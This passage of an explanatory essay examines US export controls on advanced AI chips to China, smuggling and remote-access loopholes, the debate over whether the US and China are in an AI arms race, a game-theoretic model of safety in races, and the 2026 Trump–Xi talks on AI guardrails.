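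Trump went much further after meeting President Xi Jinping later that year, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would review license applications case by case, rather than presume denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

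These limits also correspond to American products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. The rule also protects American customers by barring exports that would delay their orders and by limiting a company's shipments of a given chip to China to half the number it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

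BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is far weaker than Sullivan's, because any US lead, however small, would satisfy it.

Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had American licenses. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales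 faster.

Nvidia's sales to China then rose before stopping abruptly. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to October 25, but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

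The same week, BIS tightened the rules elsewhere. In May it had already confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need licenses to receive the chips, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centers over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, in force since November 19. Sellers need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

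As of early December, US policy allows Washington to license H200 exports to China, but the main seller has stopped shipping the chips, and BIS is closing other routes to the same computing power.

### The Pentagon's part

The Pentagon has a documented but limited role in the controls. It sits with Commerce, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury on the committee that runs the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face extra license requirements. The committee adds organizations by majority vote but must be unanimous to change an existing entry. In October 2022 it approved tighter restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. Because this required unanimity, the Pentagon must have agreed to that part of the rule. The Pentagon also reviews individual license applications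 under a 1995 executive order.

This shows that the Pentagon consented, not that it had the idea or that the pacing designation was the reason. When BIS explained the 2022 rule, it cited the intelligence agencies' assessment of China's nuclear buildup but did not cite the National Defense Strategy or use the term "pacing". Officials in both departments saw the same military buildup and worked for the same president, so they could have reached compatible policies independently.

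The timing since then counts against a strong link. Hegseth's memo calling China the "sole pacing threat" dates from March 2025. The administration restricted the H20 the following month, which is consistent with a link, but released it three months later with no known change to the memo. It eased controls on the H200 in the same month that the milder 2026 strategy came out, and trade negotiations with Beijing are a likely cause of both. The controls tightened again in November, without any public change in the Pentagon's ranking of China. In its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau wrote that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and did not mention the Pentagon.

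Economic motives have shaped the policy throughout. Sullivan described computing technologies as sources of both economic growth and military modernization. The January 2026 rule protects the supply of chips to American customers, and the government took a share of the sales. The military reasons may still be sincere, but concern about the PLA alone would not explain the 25 percent tariff.

### Smuggling, rented computing and Chinese chips

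On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips.

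Huang blamed a long supply chain, in which chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer". AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) illustrates how hard it can be to check shipments. Nvidia tried to inspect those it sent to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, where chips could sit in boxes for weeks or months before installation. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression that it did not want Nvidia to look in all the boxes. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

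His testimony established that smuggling happens but not how much. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The low figure would be a minor problem, but the high one would rival the allowances that Washington later granted to ByteDance and Tencent. That range is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence how tight the controls have been.

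Renting chips is another way around the controls, and until recently much of it may have been legal. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November rule covers all three countries, but it is too new to have shown any effect.

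There is also evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Yet DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rule. Its success is therefore better evidence of the gap in the first version of the controls than of how well the later ones work.

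Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. ByteDance's and Tencent's H200 allowances alone add up to the same number. By August 2026, James reported, Chinese chips dominated the home market. But market share is a poor measure of quality when the US and Chinese governments both restrict foreign competition. Chinese companies may be buying domestic chips because the chips are good enough or because little else is available.

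### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

Supporters argue that the controls delay Chinese developers and, through military-civil fusion, the PLA, because training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of chips. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment are essential to this argument, because without them China could make replacements for the chips it can no longer buy. BIS reasoned similarly in 2023, when it told companies complaining of short notice that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

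Critics answer that the controls give China a reason to build what it used to buy. Early on, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a company's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Huang, who has made the best-known version of the argument, said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Nvidia earns money to develop its next generation of chips, and Huawei has fewer customers to learn from. Huang stood to gain from those sales, which is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

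Supporters reply that China wanted self-reliance anyway. It had made domestic chips a national goal by 2015, in its Made in China 2025 plan, long before the rule. Beijing's rationing of the H200 in 2026, even when Washington was willing to sell it, seems to support their view. But by then Chinese officials had watched Washington restrict the H20, release it and take a cut of its sales, all within five months. Critics can therefore argue that relying on American chips would have been imprudent even for a government with no interest in self-reliance.

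The effect of the controls depends largely on whether Chinese factories can make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign equipment. If they cannot, the controls will delay China even if they strengthen its desire for self-reliance. Otherwise, the delay will be temporary and Nvidia will permanently lose the Chinese market. Huawei's limited output in 2025 favored the supporters' view, but the growth of Chinese chips since then favors the critics'.

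Both arguments assume a steady policy. Denying China advanced chips for a long time might keep it short of computing power, and selling them reliably might keep it dependent on Nvidia. The United States has done neither since April 2025. China has received some advanced chips and has learned that the supply can stop at any time.

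## The claim of a US–China AI arms race and its critics

People arguing over chip controls assume that it matters which country is ahead in AI. Many American officials go further and say the two countries are in a race, which some call an arms race. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip from a June podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

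Strictly speaking, in an arms race each side expands its military power in response to the other. Burgum's department manages federal land and the energy resources under it, so he may have been thinking more of power stations than of weapons. Ryan Hass, the podcast's host, observes that the administration often talks of a race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies.

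### The case that there is a race

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, made the fullest official case for a US–China AI race in its final report of March 2021. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his deputy was Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset Strategy at the Pentagon. The commissioners took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, and wanted the US armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. In April 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Department AI*, members of the commission described the American lead as slim and rapidly shrinking.

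With later additions, the argument is roughly this. AI could improve almost everything a military does, from finding targets to repairing trucks, as well as the economy that pays for it. The side that adopts it first may be able to act faster than its opponent can respond. Good AI also helps engineers build better AI, so a small lead may grow. If the United States slows down alone, China will build the technology anyway, and an authoritarian government will have more say in how the world uses it.

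The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the argument more commercial. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes the plan's prediction that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, military strength follows from having the most chips, models and customers.

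### Three contests under one name

People who describe an AI race usually combine a military build-up, a competition for customers, and a race to build the most capable general AI. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI did not fit scholars' usual definition of an arms race, which requires unusually fast growth in military spending on both sides. At the time, AI took up a small part of defense budgets. Scharre also compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that armies use in many ways but cannot stockpile and count like missiles.

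His argument about spending has weakened. The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and joint command and control is about four percent of its budget, and its request for drones and other autonomous systems has also grown sharply. But these are requests, and China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. Nobody can therefore use the budgets to show that both sides are expanding unusually fast, let alone that each is doing so because of the other.

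The commercial contest is easier to document. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, but that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and adapt them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Chinese developers are fond of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Two sides in an arms race would not normally use each other's technology in this way.

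The third contest is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can. The word "race" fits this contest best, because someone might reach AGI first and gain a large advantage. It is less clear whether China's government is competing. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who now directs a technology project at MIT, doubts that the race will have a clear finish, telling Brookings, "We're not gonna get some big memo once we reach AGI."

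### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers can measure the gap by finding how much earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, did this around the start of 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April, Chan judged the lag to be "several months or more" but did not measure it. Edelman said in June that the answer depended on whom one asked, and gave three, six and eighteen months as possible answers.

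The United States leads in all of these estimates, and its companies' higher spending helps explain why. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

The gap is perhaps surprisingly small given that difference. Chan attributes this to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation makes a lead harder to keep because American companies that sell access to a model also give competitors answers to train on. Chan cautions that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

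In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and in his testimony, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency and adoption as well as raw capability. Many of their models need less computing power because they use only a fraction of their parameters to process each piece of text, or store their parameters less precisely. The companies give their models away so that more people will adopt them. China also puts AI into physical machines, where its manufacturers have an advantage. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, reported building more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

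Some of these strengths may matter more to an army than the best score on a mathematics test. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems and operational data. A three-month gap could then disappear quickly. If so, a seven-month American lead in models is weak evidence of which military is ahead. China's ability to build cheap robots and drones in great numbers may be better evidence.

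Chan accepts that the two countries are competing, but his argument is about what they are competing for. He calls AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence" in a later explainer, *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. A writer in American Affairs similarly considers Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute", but thinks Beijing measures success differently. Edelman goes further, saying the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he thinks politicians use it largely to justify policies they already favor.

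### Do the two militaries react to each other?

Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, examined PLA writings in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security. PLA strategists were following American work on military AI closely, and the Third Offset Strategy had at first made them fear that the United States would pull further ahead. They then began to develop their own ideas about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be central. Kania took her title from a Chinese idea that combat may one day move too fast for humans to follow.

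This is good evidence that one side's plans influenced the other's thinking, but weaker evidence that they influenced its weapons, since officers can write about American programs without getting money for Chinese ones. Officers may also cite a rival to win funds, as some American officials do with China. The PLA had other reasons to be interested in AI, too. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which greatly impressed Chinese strategists who compared the game to command in war.

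American officials justified drones by pointing to Chinese ships and missiles much more than to Chinese AI. Each military has therefore reacted to the other to some extent, but not by matching the other's AI programs one for one.

The clearest reaction has been in industry. Chan told the committee that the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, and the earlier controls that cut Huawei off from its main chip manufacturer, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Edelman wonders whether American restrictions and statements strengthened the nationalists in Beijing and so created "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He adds that we may never know, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without those restrictions and statements.

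### What the critics fear, and the replies

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, raised the possibility that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. They argued that such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes patient discussion of how to govern AI look like a delay too risky to accept, and it can persuade other governments to start racing. An actual race would add the risk that developers neglect safety, and perhaps the risk of armed conflict. Even a clear victory would give the winner a great deal of power.

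One reply is that a government should describe a real rivalry honestly, even if the description is unhelpful. The United States also tends to do well when it has a competitor, as Edelman observes, and its rivalry with the Soviet Union produced moon landings as well as missiles. Rivalry does not rule out cooperation either, since the two countries negotiated arms control treaties while pointing thousands of warheads at each other. The treaties show that talk of a race does not always prevent agreement, though it could still make agreement harder.

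The effect on regulation is a more immediate concern. The host of a Carnegie Endowment discussion described business leaders who argue that the United States will lose to China unless it rapidly lifts its rules on AI. This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A two-week safety test would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and the loss would not grow with each release so long as developers kept working on the next model. Rules that stopped companies from building data centers for years would use up much more of that lead.

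Scharre worries that a military that fears falling behind may shorten its safety testing, and that its rival, seeing this, may do the same. This could happen without an arms race, since neither side has to spend an unusual amount of money. The preference for speed over caution in Hegseth's January 2026 AI memo looks like what Scharre feared, although the memo names no rival.

Edelman told Brookings that a war might start if an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it shot down a plane, nobody could explain what had happened, and the two governments had too little time to talk. People also tend to trust a machine's judgment over their own, but in 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false.

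Edelman also gives a reason for some calm. Fifteen years ago, officials expected cyberattacks to force them to make every decision at network speed. That mostly did not happen for the largest decisions, because the United States kept the option of responding later and by other means.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and warned that American talk of such a race might provoke one. Chan's testimony the following year supports his finding about the leaders' aims.

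A defender of the race claim can answer that China's developers are only months behind, so whatever Beijing intends now, it could join a race to AGI soon after deciding to. This is the logic of the pacing threat, and it is a reasonable argument for being prepared, but it does not show that China is racing now. It is also a better argument for watching Chinese data centers than for skipping tests on American models. Chan himself wants the United States to keep its lead in a few areas such as cyber capabilities, where a Chinese model that first found new kinds of weakness in American networks could do serious damage.

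### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could make developers less careful. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

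A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has nothing to gain by racing when these are equal:

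*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ / *e*

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety, and *s* stays at 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would race, because it could win with a safety level of almost 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from conceding.

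| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Supporters of export controls can cite this result because doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, and critics can cite it because halving the enmity does the same. A policy that increases both the lead and the enmity makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion. For example, if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

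Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity tempts it to overtake the leader. With the United States ahead, the risk therefore depends heavily on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Hostile language from Washington could raise the risk by alarming Beijing, even if the speakers do not mean it.

Less intuitively, the model also implies that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models might therefore encourage risk-taking when the gap is small. However, secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so the paper does not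 simply recommend it.

The race model depends on there being a single prize that the first team wins outright. If the follower can match the leader's AI system seven months later, or mostly wants AI to improve its factories, it has less reason to take risks with safety. The race model may then fit American AI companies, several of which want to reach AGI first, better than it fits the United States and China.

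### The talks of September and November 2026

Direct talks are one way to reduce enmity. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's summit with President Trump in Washington. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the dialogue the two countries' first on AI, though their governments had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

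News outlets disagreed about what the summit achieved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the channel as settled. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports only that the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other of AI incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments", which fits Mills's account. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xi said AI should remain "under human control", while Trump wanted to leave American regulation as it was.

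Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Yet according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump also said, without giving details, that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China's account again called for human control of AI.

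US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview on November 20. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it.

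The word "involved" could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a person switches the system on. It is also unclear which decisions the leaders had in mind. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an understanding about major military decisions, which is narrower than Bessent's version, and notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

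In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that commitment in its written account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding would cover far more weapons if Bessent described it correctly, but neither government has published a text that the other could hold it to.
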